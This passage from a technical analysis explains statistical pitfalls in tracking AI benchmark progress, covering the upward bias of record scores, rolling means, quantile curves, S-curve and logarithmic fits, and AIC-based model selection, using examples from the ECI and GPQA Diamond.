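The size of this bias is easy to work out for two equally able models. Suppose each score equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. Their average is correct in the long run, so the bias is half the expected distance. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The bias is therefore

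½ × 0.80 × 1.41s ≈ 0.56s

The highest of n models' scores is below a given level only if all n scores are. If each score has probability p of being below that level, the probability that they all are is pⁿ. For ten models, pⁿ is 50% when p is 93.3%, which corresponds to a level 1.50s above the true score. This level is the median of the highest score, and the mean is slightly higher, at 1.54s above the true score.

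On a test with 198 questions, like GPQA Diamond, the measured score of a model with a true score of 70% has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 198), or about 3.3 percentage points. The table gives the average bias when every model has this true score.

| Equally able models | Bias in standard deviations | Bias with independent errors (points) | Bias if errors have a correlation of 0.5 (points) |
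|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.2 | 5.8 |

If a hundred equally able models took this test with independent errors, the best would score about 78%, and the frontier would rise eight points without any real progress.

The same thing happens whenever people choose the option with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for business decisions, where the chosen project tends to turn out worse than estimated. With three equally good options, the shortfall averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error.

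Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, study how luck can raise the winning score in machine-learning contests. In one contest, 3,558 teams predicted people's obesity risk on 13,840 test cases. The winner got 91.16% right, but the confidence interval around that score included the scores of 921 teams. Møllersen and Holsbø estimated that if luck had helped produce the winning score, the best method's true accuracy could be 90.5%.

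A lucky record also makes it harder for better models to set the next one. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 classifiers (programs that sort items into categories), each with a true accuracy of 90%. On a test of 3,000 cases, the top score averaged 91.7%. A new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91.1% would reach that score only one time in ten. On a frontier chart, luck can therefore make a jump too large and the flat step after it too long.

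### Shared questions reduce the bias

The calculation above assumes that the models' errors are independent, but models usually answer the same questions. If a test happens to contain unusually easy questions, most models will score too high. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that scores are likely to be positively correlated even across unrelated models, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

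Suppose the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. Each error then has a shared part and an individual part with a standard deviation of s√(1 − ρ). The shared part moves every score equally, so it can't affect which model comes first. Only the individual part contributes to the bias of the maximum, so the correlation multiplies that bias by √(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.5, this factor is 0.71, which gives the last column of the table.

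Møllersen and Holsbø's simulation shows the same effect. With independent errors, the best of the 1,000 equally good classifiers scored 1.73 points too high on average. With a correlation of 0.36, which they derived from how often leading image classifiers agree, the bias fell to 1.40 points. The formula gives 0.8 × 1.73, or 1.38. When the classifiers also differed in ability, the bias fell to 1.01 points, because the weaker ones had little chance of coming first.

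The shared part of the error still affects the level of the curve. If the questions are too easy, every score is too high, and so is the frontier. But when all models take the same test, this error affects early and late models similarly, so it affects the slope less.

Correlation between two models' errors also makes it easier to tell whether a new record is really better than the old one. For two models scoring near 70% on the 198-question test, the difference has a standard error of 4.6 points if their errors are independent and 3.3 points if the correlation is 0.5. Miller therefore recommends comparing two models question by question instead of treating their scores as separate measurements.

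The bias is probably modest for the ECI. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. If Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were equally able and their scores had independent errors, the higher score would be about 1.1 points too high on average, which is roughly a month of progress at the current pace.

### More frequent releases can look like faster progress

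A constant bias would raise the whole frontier without changing its slope, but this bias grows with the number of models near the top. On the 198-question test, going from two equally able models to ten adds 3.2 points to the expected best score if errors are independent. If developers release more models each year, some of the rise in the frontier may come from this effect.

Release frequency can also matter when scores contain no noise. Suppose the best achievable score rises steadily by 12 points a year, and each new model reaches it on its release date. With one release a year, the stepped curve matches the achievable score on release day and falls 12 points behind just before the next release, so the average gap is 6 points. With monthly releases, the average gap is half a point. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore raise the stepped curve by an average of 5.5 points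 relative to the achievable score, even though ability kept rising at the same rate.

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI prepared the frontier data in four ways to test whether the preparation affected its conclusions. The main conclusions held for all four.

Fitting the trend only to models that set a record makes each record one data point, so a month with two records counts twice as much as a year with one. Epoch AI usually fits trends this way, and METR has also done so.

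For named releases, Epoch AI takes the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaves out minor variants. A model stays in the data even if it scores below an earlier one, so this method favours lucky scores less. Busy periods still get more weight, but only if these three companies release more main models. The method requires a judgement about what counts as a minor variant. It would also miss a record from another developer, though all 18 records in the September table come from these three companies.

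The daily maximum has one data point per day, equal to the best score so far. Each day has the same weight, so periods with many model releases don't count extra, but a model that leads for a long time has more influence on the fit because it contributes more points. This version also has the lag described above.

Daily interpolation joins each record to the next with a straight line and reads off a value for every day. Each day has equal weight, and the line removes most of the lag. But the values between two records depend on the later one, which nobody knew at the time. An analyst testing forecasts on past data has to make sure these values don't reveal a future record.

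Fitting a single straight line to the 18 records in the September table shows the effect of these weights. The line is a crude summary because the pace changed over the period, but it makes the comparison simple.

| Preparation | Data points | Share of points from GPT-4's lead | Slope (ECI points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 18 | 6% | 13.6 |
| Daily maximum | 1,184 | 30% | 12.4 |
| Daily interpolation | 1,184 | 30% | 12.7 |

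All three slopes come from the same 18 scores. The daily versions have lower slopes mainly because they give GPT-4's long lead five times as much weight.

The daily versions have 66 times as many points but no more information. Standard formulas for the error of a slope assume that the points are independent, so they would give margins of error that are far too narrow for the daily data, by a factor of about eight if the scatter around the line stayed the same.

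Analysts face the same choice of weights when they score a curve's predictions. For records and named releases, Epoch AI averaged the errors in two ways, weighting each release equally in one and each day equally in the other, so that periods with many releases wouldn't dominate both results.

### The same curve in economics

The frontier in this section is a cumulative maximum, which economists also use to study how efficient firms are. To estimate the largest output a firm could produce with a given amount of input, such as labour, they can take the highest output among all firms that use no more than that amount. This estimate is called the free disposal hull, and it becomes our frontier when release date replaces input and benchmark score replaces output. *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory* (Daouia, Florens and Simar, 2010) applies methods of this kind to the French postal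 services.

In the standard theory, every firm really achieved its recorded output. The estimated frontier can therefore only be too low, since the best firm in the data may be worse than the best possible firm. Benchmark frontiers can be too low for the same reason, because developers may be able to build better models than they have released. But benchmark scores also contain noise, which pushes the frontier up.

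Daouia and colleagues call the free disposal hull "very non-robust to extremes", because a single outlier can change it. *Partial frontiers are not quantiles* (2022) describes two less sensitive alternatives. The order-m frontier is the expected highest output among m firms drawn at random from those with no more than the given input. Fixing m stops the bias from growing just because the data contain more firms. The order-α frontier is a quantile of output among all firms with no more than the given input, such as the level that 95% of them don't exceed.

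The 95% version, applied to the ECI on 9 June 2026, gives 154.6, about eight points below the frontier. Claude Fable 5's exact score doesn't affect that value as long as the score stays above it. But the calculation includes every model since March 2023, so the result depends on how many old, weak models the table contains.

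## Rolling means and quantile curves as alternatives

The frontier depends on a handful of record-setting models. A rolling mean uses all the others too. It is the average score of the models that came out within a moving window of time. For a window of length w that ends on date t,

rolling mean(t) = (sum of sᵢ for models with t − w < tᵢ ≤ t) / (number of those models)

This is a trailing window, which uses no scores from after date t. A centred window runs from t − w/2 to t + w/2. *Moving averages*, an entry in an online statistics reference, mentions both kinds. A centred window follows a steady trend without delay, but it needs scores from after date t, so the curve has to stop half a window before the latest data. A centred window also causes the same problem as daily interpolation when analysts test forecasts on past data.

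The window can also cover a fixed number of models instead of a fixed period. *Windowing operations*, in the manual for the Python data library pandas, covers both options. They can give very different results when many models come out close together. In the September 2026 ECI table, the last ten models at the end of August 2024 span about seven weeks. A month later, the last ten all come from the week of 18 to 24 September, so the average leaves out o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models, which were less than three weeks old. A fixed period avoids this but can be nearly empty. The table has no models from October 2023, for example.

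### How far the mean lags

Suppose scores rise steadily by r points a year from a starting level a, and models come out at even intervals. The newest model in a trailing window has just come out and the oldest has age w, so their average age is w/2. Because the scores lie on a straight line, their average is the height of that line w/2 ago:

rolling mean(t) = a + r × (t − w/2)

If scores rise by 14 ECI points a year, the rolling mean is about 1.8 points too low with a three-month window and 7 points too low with a twelve-month window. When releases are uneven, the lag is the average age of the models in the window. At the end of August 2024, the average age in a three-month window was 53 days, a week more than half the window's length.

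A constant lag doesn't change the slope. But if progress suddenly speeds up, the mean takes a full window to reach the new pace.

Longer windows smooth out more noise but react later to changes. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, tried several lengths on a series of 99 values. The typical forecasting error was 104 with an average of three values, 102 with five and 104 with nine, but 118 with nineteen, because that average reacted far too late. Any length from three to nine would have been reasonable. Nau's series had almost no overall trend, and shorter windows work better when there is one.

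### Who happens to release

The table below shows how window length affects the rolling mean around the arrival of reasoning models. Each mean covers whole calendar months, ending with the month shown.

| Measure (ECI) | July 2024 | August 2024 | September 2024, as listed | September 2024, dates corrected | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 130.0 | 130.0 | 136.6 | 136.6 | 162.5 |
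| One-month mean | 123.8 | 129.1 | 119.6 | 125.7 | 154.7 |
| Three-month mean | 122.5 | 123.1 | 121.4 | 125.1 | 153.3 |
| Six-month mean | 116.9 | 120.6 | 120.7 | 122.3 | 151.6 |
| Twelve-month mean | 112.9 | 113.0 | 115.3 | 115.9 | 150.0 |

In September 2024, the frontier made its largest jump in the table, while the monthly mean fell by 9.5 points. August's mean was high because the only model that month was an update of GPT-4o. September had twelve models, including six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which averaged 107.5. Without those six, September's mean would have been 131.7.

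Part of the fall comes from wrong dates. The ECI table lists all six Qwen2.5-Coder sizes under 18 September, and Epoch AI's *Qwen2.5-Coder-32B* page gives the same date for the largest. But *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024), written that September, describes only two sizes, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the models, later announced the other four as new, and Willison (2024) wrote about that release on 12 November. Moving the four to November raises September's mean to 125.7 and lowers November's from 119.4 to 112.6. The eight-week error therefore changes each monthly mean by six or seven points, though it hardly affects the frontier because the four models are weak.

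A longer window dilutes a burst of weak releases. With the listed dates, the three-month mean falls by 1.7 points in September, the six-month mean barely moves and the twelve-month mean rises. But the mean over a long window also changes when old models drop out. The six-month mean rose by 3.7 points in August 2024, although only one model came out that month. Nine models from February, averaging 107.2, had left the window, which accounts for 3.4 of the 3.7 points. Nau suggests a tapered average, which gives the newest and oldest values half weight so that each value enters and leaves more gradually.

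In the summer of 2026 the mean and the frontier again moved in opposite directions. Claude Fable 5 set a record in June, but the monthly mean slipped from 152.3 to 151.4. July's twelve releases then averaged 154.7, the highest monthly mean so far, although none of them set a record.

The mix of models can also distort the trend over several years. From July 2024 to July 2026, the twelve-month mean rose by 37 points and the frontier by 32.5, but some of the narrowing between them probably comes from a change in which models testers run. In the first window, 18 of the 57 models have names that give a size of 9 billion parameters or less, compared with none of the 76 in the last window, although developers still make small models.

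### When to plot the mean, and how to repair it

The mean suits questions about models in general, such as whether other models are improving while the top score stays flat. During GPT-4's long lead, for example, models released from March to August 2023 averaged 101.6, and those released from September to February averaged 106.2. The rise is still more than four points if the weakest model is dropped from each period. The mean also limits the effect of one lucky score, since an error of 6 points on one of twelve models moves the average by half a point. It doesn't describe the models that people typically use, because it counts an obscure model as much as a popular one.

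A median may be enough if the problem is a few very weak models. With the corrected dates, the monthly median rises from 126.2 in July 2024 to 129.1 in August and 129.7 in September. With the listed dates, it falls to 122.4 in September because half of that month's models are Qwen coding models, which is enough to pull the median down.

Another fix is to keep only flagships, the strongest model from each developer. Taking each developer's best release of the month gives 127.8, 129.1 and 131.0 for the same three months, whichever dates we use for the Qwen models. But a developer's best release that month may not be a flagship. In October 2024 Anthropic was the only developer with a release in the table, and the measure rose to 134.3. In November it dropped to 119.4, partly because INTELLECT-1, which scored 100.2, was its developers' only release and counted as much as OpenAI's best.

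A more stable version fixes a list of developers and averages the best score each has achieved so far. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, this average was 128.0 in both July and August 2024, 130.8 in September, 131.5 in October and 131.7 in November. It can't fall, and releasing a small model doesn't change it. But it has the upward bias of any best-so-far score, and it depends on which developers are on the list. For example, Mistral's best score of 142.5 lowers the July 2026 average to 154.9.

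### Quantile curves

A quantile curve, like the order-α frontier, lies between the average and the best score. For the 76 models in the twelve months to July 2026, the 90% quantile is 157.7, the score of Claude Opus 4.8. It rose by 13.1 points from 144.6 a year earlier, while the frontier rose by 15.0 and the twelve-month mean by 16.8. The choice of dates did not affect the quantile in September 2024, when it rose from 127.5 to 129.1 with either set.

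Quantile regression replaces the moving window with a single formula for the whole period. It works like least squares, except that it minimises a different penalty, the pinball loss. For a model whose score is u points above the curve, the loss is

τ × u if u is positive, and (1 − τ) × |u| if u is negative

where τ is the chosen quantile. With τ = 0.98, a model above the curve costs 0.98 per point of distance and a model below it costs 0.02, so the fit pushes the curve up until few models remain above it.

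The total loss for a flat line is lowest when 98% of the models are below it. If two of 100 models are above the line, raising it slightly reduces the loss on those two by 2 × 0.98 = 1.96 per unit of height and increases the loss on the rest by 98 × 0.02 = 1.96, so the changes cancel. If three models were above the line, raising it would still reduce the total.

Estimating an extreme quantile takes a lot of data. Only 2% of models should lie above a 98% curve, which is one or two of the 76 models in the last year of the ECI table. The curve would be almost as sensitive to single scores as the frontier is. A 90% curve, with seven or eight models above it, is a more sensible choice for a table of this size.

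### A quantile curve from thousands of models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had enough data to fit a 98% quantile curve. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download, and tested another 2,400 themselves. The main input to their curve is training compute rather than release date, because they wanted to know what score a developer with a given computing budget can expect to reach. They studied change over time by comparing curves from different periods.

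Many of the models are modified versions of the same base model, and Zhang and colleagues gave each one the training compute of its base. On each of six benchmarks they fitted an S-shaped curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, y₀ is the lower level of the curve, L is its height and β sets how steeply it rises. At 10²⁴ training operations, the curve gives 83% on IFEval (instruction following), 54% on MATH Lvl 5 (hard mathematics problems) and 42% on GPQA.

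Zhang and colleagues had two main reasons for not fitting the highest scores. The number of models varies widely between levels of compute, so luck would inflate the maximum more at some levels than at others. Some top scores are also hard to believe. One modified version of Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on MATH Lvl 5, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. They didn't investigate the cause, but a general improvement in training would probably have shown up in other versions too.

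To check the curves, they divided the leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted each curve to one period and measured the share of models in the next period that fell below it. This share differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. A more flexible curve did slightly worse, at 2.4 points.

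On four of the benchmarks (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and two reasoning tests), the overall share of models at or below the curve stayed within two points of 98%. That is a loose standard, because at 96% twice as many models beat the curve as intended. MATH Lvl 5 was the main exception, and IFEval also drifted, with too many later models above the earliest curve.

The 2,400 additional models extended the test to releases up to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. The old curves still lay above nearly all the best new scores, except on MATH Lvl 5, where models with high training compute scored well above them. Progress over time may still have continued on the other benchmarks, because the best score can rise each year while the curve of score against compute stays fixed, if developers keep using more compute.

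Zhang and colleagues also fitted a curve with both size and time in it:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg + θxg

In this formula x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, φ(t) is a smooth trend over time, and g is 0 in the early period and 1 in the late one. The last term lets the advantage of larger models change between the periods. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 98% level rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Lvl 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this rise comes from more compute rather than better technique, because developers can train a model of the same size on more data.

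Comparing the two kinds of curve helps to separate these causes. If compute is six times parameters times tokens, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens uses about 10²⁴ operations. For that budget, the compute curve gives 56% on MMLU-Pro, and the size-and-time curve gives 52% at the end of the data. On MATH Lvl 5, the compute curve gives 54% and the size-and-time curve gives 94%. Compute alone predicts scores on the knowledge test fairly well, but its predictions for mathematics were about 40 points too low by early 2026.

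## Choosing and fitting a curve

The table lists six formulas that analysts commonly fit to scores. The last column uses an example in which one model scores 40 and another, released a year later, scores 60. It gives each formula's forecast for two years after the second release.

| Curve | Formula | Parameters | What happens later | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | a + bt | 2 | The same gain every year | 100 |
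| Logarithm | a + b ln(t − t₀) | 3, or 2 if t₀ is fixed | Ever smaller gains, but no ceiling | 80 |
| Exponential | a + b e^(rt) | 3, or 2 if a = 0 | Ever larger gains | 135 |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (T − t) | 3, or 2 if a = 0 | Infinite at date T | Infinite |
| Logistic | g + (m − g) / (1 + e^(−k(t − c))) | 4, or 2 if g and m are fixed | Levels off at m | 88 |
| Gompertz | g + (m − g) e^(−e^(−k(t − c))) | 4, or 2 if g and m are fixed | Levels off at m | 85 |

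In the last two formulas, g is the floor, m is the ceiling, k is the steepness and c is the date of the inflection point, when growth is fastest. At that date the logistic curve is halfway from floor to ceiling, while the Gompertz curve is only 37% of the way up and so spends longer slowing down.

For the forecasts, the exponential and the hyperbola have a = 0, the logarithm uses time measured from a year before the first score, and the two S-curves run from 0 to 100. With these settings, every curve passes exactly through both scores. The curves therefore fit the data equally well, but their forecasts range from 80 to infinity.

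The ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon have no maximum, so any of the six curves could describe them. On a percentage score, only the S-curves stay between 0 and 100. A line can still summarize the middle of the range well, and clipping it at 0 and 100 is an easy way to keep it within those limits. Ho and colleagues tried a clipped line in place of the S-curve that links capability to benchmark scores in their index.

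### The starting date of a logarithm

A logarithmic curve never stops rising, although its slowing growth can make it look like a natural choice for a score that is levelling off. The one in the table gains 20 points each time the elapsed time doubles. It gives 40 after one year, 60 after two, 80 after four and 100 after eight, then rises past 100.

The forecast also depends on t₀, the date from which time is measured. If t₀ is one year before the first score, the two models fall at years 1 and 2, so b = 20 / ln 2 = 28.9. Two years after the second model, at year 4, the forecast is 40 + 28.9 × ln 4 = 80. If t₀ is three years before the first score, the models fall at years 3 and 4, so b = 20 / ln(4/3) = 69.5. The forecast for the same date, now year 6, is 40 + 69.5 × ln(6/3) = 88. Moving t₀ further back makes the curve straighter, and its forecast approaches the straight line's forecast of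 100.

The logistic curve also forecasts 88, but ten years after the second score it is just below 100, while the logarithm with the three-year start has reached 147.

Analysts can easily choose a starting date by accident. Many people write ln(t + 1), with t measured from the first model, because ln 0 is undefined. If t is in years, the clock starts one year before the first model and the forecast is 80. If t is in days, it starts one day before and the forecast is 64. Spreadsheets typically store dates as the number of days since about 1900, so a logarithm fitted to those numbers is almost a straight line. For a first model released in 2023, the forecast would be 99.5.

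An analyst can instead let the fitting program estimate t₀, but the result may be absurd. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists three scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test: 43.9% for GPT-3 in May 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 88.7% for GPT-4o in May 2024. A logarithmic curve passes through all three only if t₀ is about two days before GPT-3's release. That curve implies a score above 60% one month after the release. A chart with a logarithmic trend should therefore state t₀ and show the forecast for at least one other reasonable value.

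### Fitting a logistic curve through log-odds

If the floor and ceiling are known, a logistic curve can be turned into a straight line. Suppose two models came out two years apart and scored 20% and 80% on a test with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%.

1. Divide each score by its distance from the ceiling to get the odds. They are 20/80 = 0.25 and 80/20 = 4.
2. Take the natural logarithm of the odds. The log-odds are −1.39 and +1.39.
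3. Fit a line to the log-odds. It rises by 2.77 in two years, or 1.39 a year.
4. Extend the line. After two more years it reaches 4.16.
5. Convert back with 1 / (1 + e^(−4.16)), which gives 98.5%.

The odds rose 16-fold in the first two years, so the curve rises another 16-fold over the next two, from odds of 4 to 64, which is a score of 64/65, or 98.5%. With more than two models, the third step uses ordinary least squares.

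If the floor isn't 0% or the ceiling isn't 100%, the analyst first corrects the scores for the difference. With a ceiling of 95%, the same two scores give a forecast of 94.1%. A score exactly at the floor or ceiling has no finite log-odds, so the analyst has to leave it out or move it slightly inside the range.

The alternative is to fit the S-curve directly by nonlinear least squares. A program starts with a guess for the parameters and adjusts them until the sum of squared residuals stops shrinking, with each residual measured in percentage points. This method can also estimate the ceiling, although a reliable estimate may take much more data. The program can stop at a poor solution, so the fit is worth repeating from several starting guesses.

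Pimpale and colleagues fix the ceiling in advance. They set it at 1 for every benchmark except RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which scores can exceed 1. For RE-Bench, they use 1.67, based on an estimate of the best performance achievable on each task.

### Why the two methods disagree near the ceiling

Converting scores to log-odds stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. One percentage point equals about 0.04 in log-odds around 50% and 0.21 around 95%, about five times as much. Least-squares fitting squares each error, so a one-point miss at 95% counts about 28 times as much as one at 50%, whereas the two count equally in a direct fit to the scores.

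Suppose a third model comes out two years after the one that scored 80%, and it scores 95% instead of the predicted 98.5%. This table shows the heights of the two refitted curves.

| Year | Score (%) | Fitted through log-odds (%) | Fitted directly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 23 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 73 | 79 |
| 4 | 95 | 96 | 98 |

The log-odds fit comes within a point of the last score but, as a result, misses the middle one by 7 points. The direct fit hardly moves, because missing the last score counts as an error of only 3 points.

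Sampling error varies with the score, so neither an unweighted fit to log-odds nor a direct fit to the scores weights the data correctly. On a test with 198 questions, the error is about 3.6 points for a score of 50% and 1.5 points for a score of 95%. In log-odds, these errors become 0.14 and 0.33. An unweighted log-odds fit therefore gives too much influence to scores near the ceiling, while a direct fit ignores their greater precision in points. Weighting each log-odds value by n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of questions and p is the score as a fraction, corrects for sampling error. It doesn't correct for a wrong ceiling, which distorts high scores the most. A score of 95% has log-odds of 2.9 if the ceiling is 100% but 3.9 if it is 97%, so the direct fit is safer when several scores are that high.

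The same problem affects time horizons. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so its trend is exponential in minutes. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve with a free ceiling to the horizons themselves, using 15 record-setting models. A 20% miss is 24 minutes on a two-hour horizon and 48 seconds on a four-minute one. Because the logistic fit squares these errors, the first counts 900 times as much as the second, while on a logarithmic scale they count equally. The latest models have the longest horizons, so they largely determine the shape of the logistic curve.

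The logistic's mean squared error was 27 squared minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But only the logistic was fitted to minimize that error, and Ge and colleagues note that the two aren't directly comparable.

### Four curves on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI has published dated scores from its own runs of GPQA Diamond, so the scores all come from one tester. They include twelve record highs between June 2023 and September 2025, from GPT-4's 31% to Grok 4's 87%. The next table shows four curves fitted to these records, with t in years from 13 June 2023. The exponential is a line fitted to the logarithms of the scores. The logistic, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, is a line fitted to the log-odds. The typical miss is the square root of the average squared residual.

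| Curve | Fitted formula | Typical miss (points) | Forecast for mid-October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 32.8 e^(0.503t) | 3.4 | 176 |
| Line | 29.3 + 28.4t | 3.4 | 124 |
| Logistic | log-odds = −0.94 + 1.33t | 4.1 | 97 |
| Logarithm | 25.4 + 51.7 ln(t + 1) | 5.6 | 101 |

The best score Epoch AI had measured by then was 96.4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to LLM Reference's *GPQA*, which collects results from many testers. The exponential and the line fit the twelve records best but gave the worst forecasts, passing 100% at the end of August 2025 and in December 2025, respectively. Even the logarithm passed 100% in early September 2026. Setting its time zero three years before the first record, instead of one year, would have raised its forecast to 111%.

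The logistic forecast was less than a percentage point too high, and other fitting choices change it little. Fitting directly in percentage points gives a forecast of 96.6%, and setting the floor at 25% gives 98.6%. But this accuracy is weak evidence for the logistic shape in particular, because the best score was already 87% by mid-2025, and any curve that kept rising and stopped at 100% would have been fairly close.

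### AIC and BIC

A curve with more parameters can bend closer to the points, so its residuals will usually be smaller even if the extra bends mean nothing. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) add a penalty for each parameter. For least-squares fits, apart from a constant that doesn't affect comparisons, they are

AIC = n ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n

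Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of parameters, including one for the size of the scatter around the curve. A lower AIC is better, and only differences between curves matter. If the first curve's AIC is d higher than the second's, e^(−d/2) estimates how likely the first is to be the better approximation, relative to the second. A difference of 2 gives 0.37, which is weak evidence for the second curve, while a difference of 10 gives 0.007.

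The AIC and BIC penalties differ most in large datasets. With seven points, BIC adds 1.95 per parameter, slightly less than the 2 that AIC adds. The original ECI model used 1,324 scores to estimate 253 parameters, so BIC added 7.2 per parameter. That is why Ho and colleagues report an AIC of −6,490 but a BIC of −5,178 for the same fit.

Both criteria can compare only curves fitted to the same data on the same scale, so an AIC computed from log-odds can't be compared with one computed from percentage points. On the twelve GPQA Diamond records, with every curve fitted in points, the line's AIC is 12.2 lower than the logarithm's and 3.6 lower than the logistic's. AIC therefore selects the line over a curve that forecast far better, because the formula doesn't account for the maximum score.

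### Krakauer's five frontiers

Krakauer used AIC to choose among a line, a four-parameter logistic curve and a four-parameter Gompertz curve on five benchmarks, including the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH and the programming test HumanEval. The scores come mainly from developers' own reports, so the test settings vary.

| Benchmark | Points | Selected curve | Fitted ceiling | AIC, line | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, logistic |
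|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 94% | 27.0 | 26.1 | 25.9 |
| GSM8K | 10 | Line | – | 43.5 | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| MATH | 9 | Line | – | 36.0 | 44.8 | 43.5 |
| HumanEval | 10 | Gompertz | 104% | 37.0 | 34.7 | 35.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 92% | 29.6 | 16.8 | 16.7 |

Most of these differences are small. The logistic and Gompertz values never differ by more than 1.3, so the data give almost no basis for choosing between the two S-curves. On MMLU the line is only 1.1 behind the logistic, which makes it 58% as likely as the logistic to be the better approximation. An S-curve is clearly better than the line only on GPQA Diamond.

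The ceiling of 104% for HumanEval is impossible. Krakauer reasonably takes it to mean that the benchmark isn't saturated yet, but the number itself is useless as a forecast. The 92% ceiling for GPQA Diamond is possible, though newer models have already passed it.

The MATH result looks wrong for a different reason. A logistic curve with a free floor and ceiling is almost straight near its middle, so a wide enough one can closely match any line. Its residuals should therefore be about as small as the line's or smaller, and its AIC should be at most about 4 higher, the penalty for two extra parameters. Instead, its AIC is 7.5 higher, probably because the program stopped before it found the best logistic or because limits on the parameters excluded it. A line may still be the right choice for MATH, but the 7.5-point difference in AIC isn't reliable.

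### The correction for small samples

AIC is an approximation that works well only when there are many more points than parameters. With few points it tends to select curves that are too complicated. The corrected version, AICc, adds a term that grows quickly as k approaches n:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

With the scatter included, k is 3 for a line and 5 for a four-parameter curve.

| Points | Added for a line | Added for a four-parameter curve |
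|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 60 |
| 8 | 6 | 30 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 20 |
| 10 | 4 | 15 |

On MMLU, the correction raises the logistic from 25.9 to 85.9 and the line from 27.0 to 35.0, so the logistic goes from 1.1 ahead to 51 behind. Some programs don't count the scatter as a parameter in k, which reduces the correction to 20 for the logistic and 3 for the line, but the line is still ahead by 16. The line is also ahead on HumanEval under either count.

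For GPQA Diamond, the line is ahead by 11 if k includes the scatter, but the logistic is ahead by 2 if it doesn't. Statisticians derived the correction for formulas that are linear in their parameters, so it is only a rough guide for S-curves. A result that reverses with how k is counted shouldn't decide between the two curves.

The corrected values show that seven points are too few to estimate four parameters. They don't show that MMLU scores will keep rising in a straight line, which would soon take them past 100%. It is better to fix the logistic's floor and ceiling from what is known about the test, such as the score from guessing and the share of faulty questions. The logistic then has two free parameters, like the line, and gets the same penalty.

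### Reading the residuals

AIC only compares curves with each other, so the curve it ranks best may still fit badly. Looking at the residuals in order of release date can reveal a poor fit. If a curve has the right shape, the points should fall above and below it in no particular order. A long run of points on one side suggests that the curve has the wrong shape.

An undated blog post, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, applies this check to charts that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton management professor, published in 2026. On GPQA Diamond, Mollick drew an exponential that reached 100% at the end of 2025 and then stayed flat. All eight models since the autumn scored below the curve. The post argues that a straight line would fit better and a logistic better still.

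If each model were equally likely to score above or below the curve, eight in a row would score below it once in 256 cases. This slightly overstates the evidence against the curve, because no model can score above it once it reaches 100%, but that limit also makes the curve unsuitable.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, Mollick's exponential curve was too high for the earliest and latest models and too low for those in between. This suggests that the scores bend upwards less than the curve does, though there are only nine scores.

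Small residuals can be misleading too. Mollick's curve for GDPval, which measures how often a model's work is at least as good as a human expert's, fitted its five points closely. The curve was at 87% on 5 March and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% about seven weeks later.

The next table gives the residuals for the twelve GPQA Diamond records from Epoch AI.

| Record | Release date | Score (%) | Exponential | Line | Logistic | Logarithm |
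|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 June 2023 | 31 | −1.8 | +1.7 | +2.9 | +5.6 |
| Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | 35 | +0.9 | +3.6 | +4.8 | +5.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 42 | +1.9 | +1.4 | +2.0 | −0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 47 | 0.0 | −2.6 | −3.3 | −6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 49 | −3.1 | −6.3 | −8.0 | −10.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 54 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −6.4 | −7.8 |
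| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 62 | +0.4 | −2.8 | −5.5 | −5.4 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 77 | +6.7 | +4.7 | +2.4 | +3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 80 | +2.7 | +2.3 | +0.9 | +3.1 |
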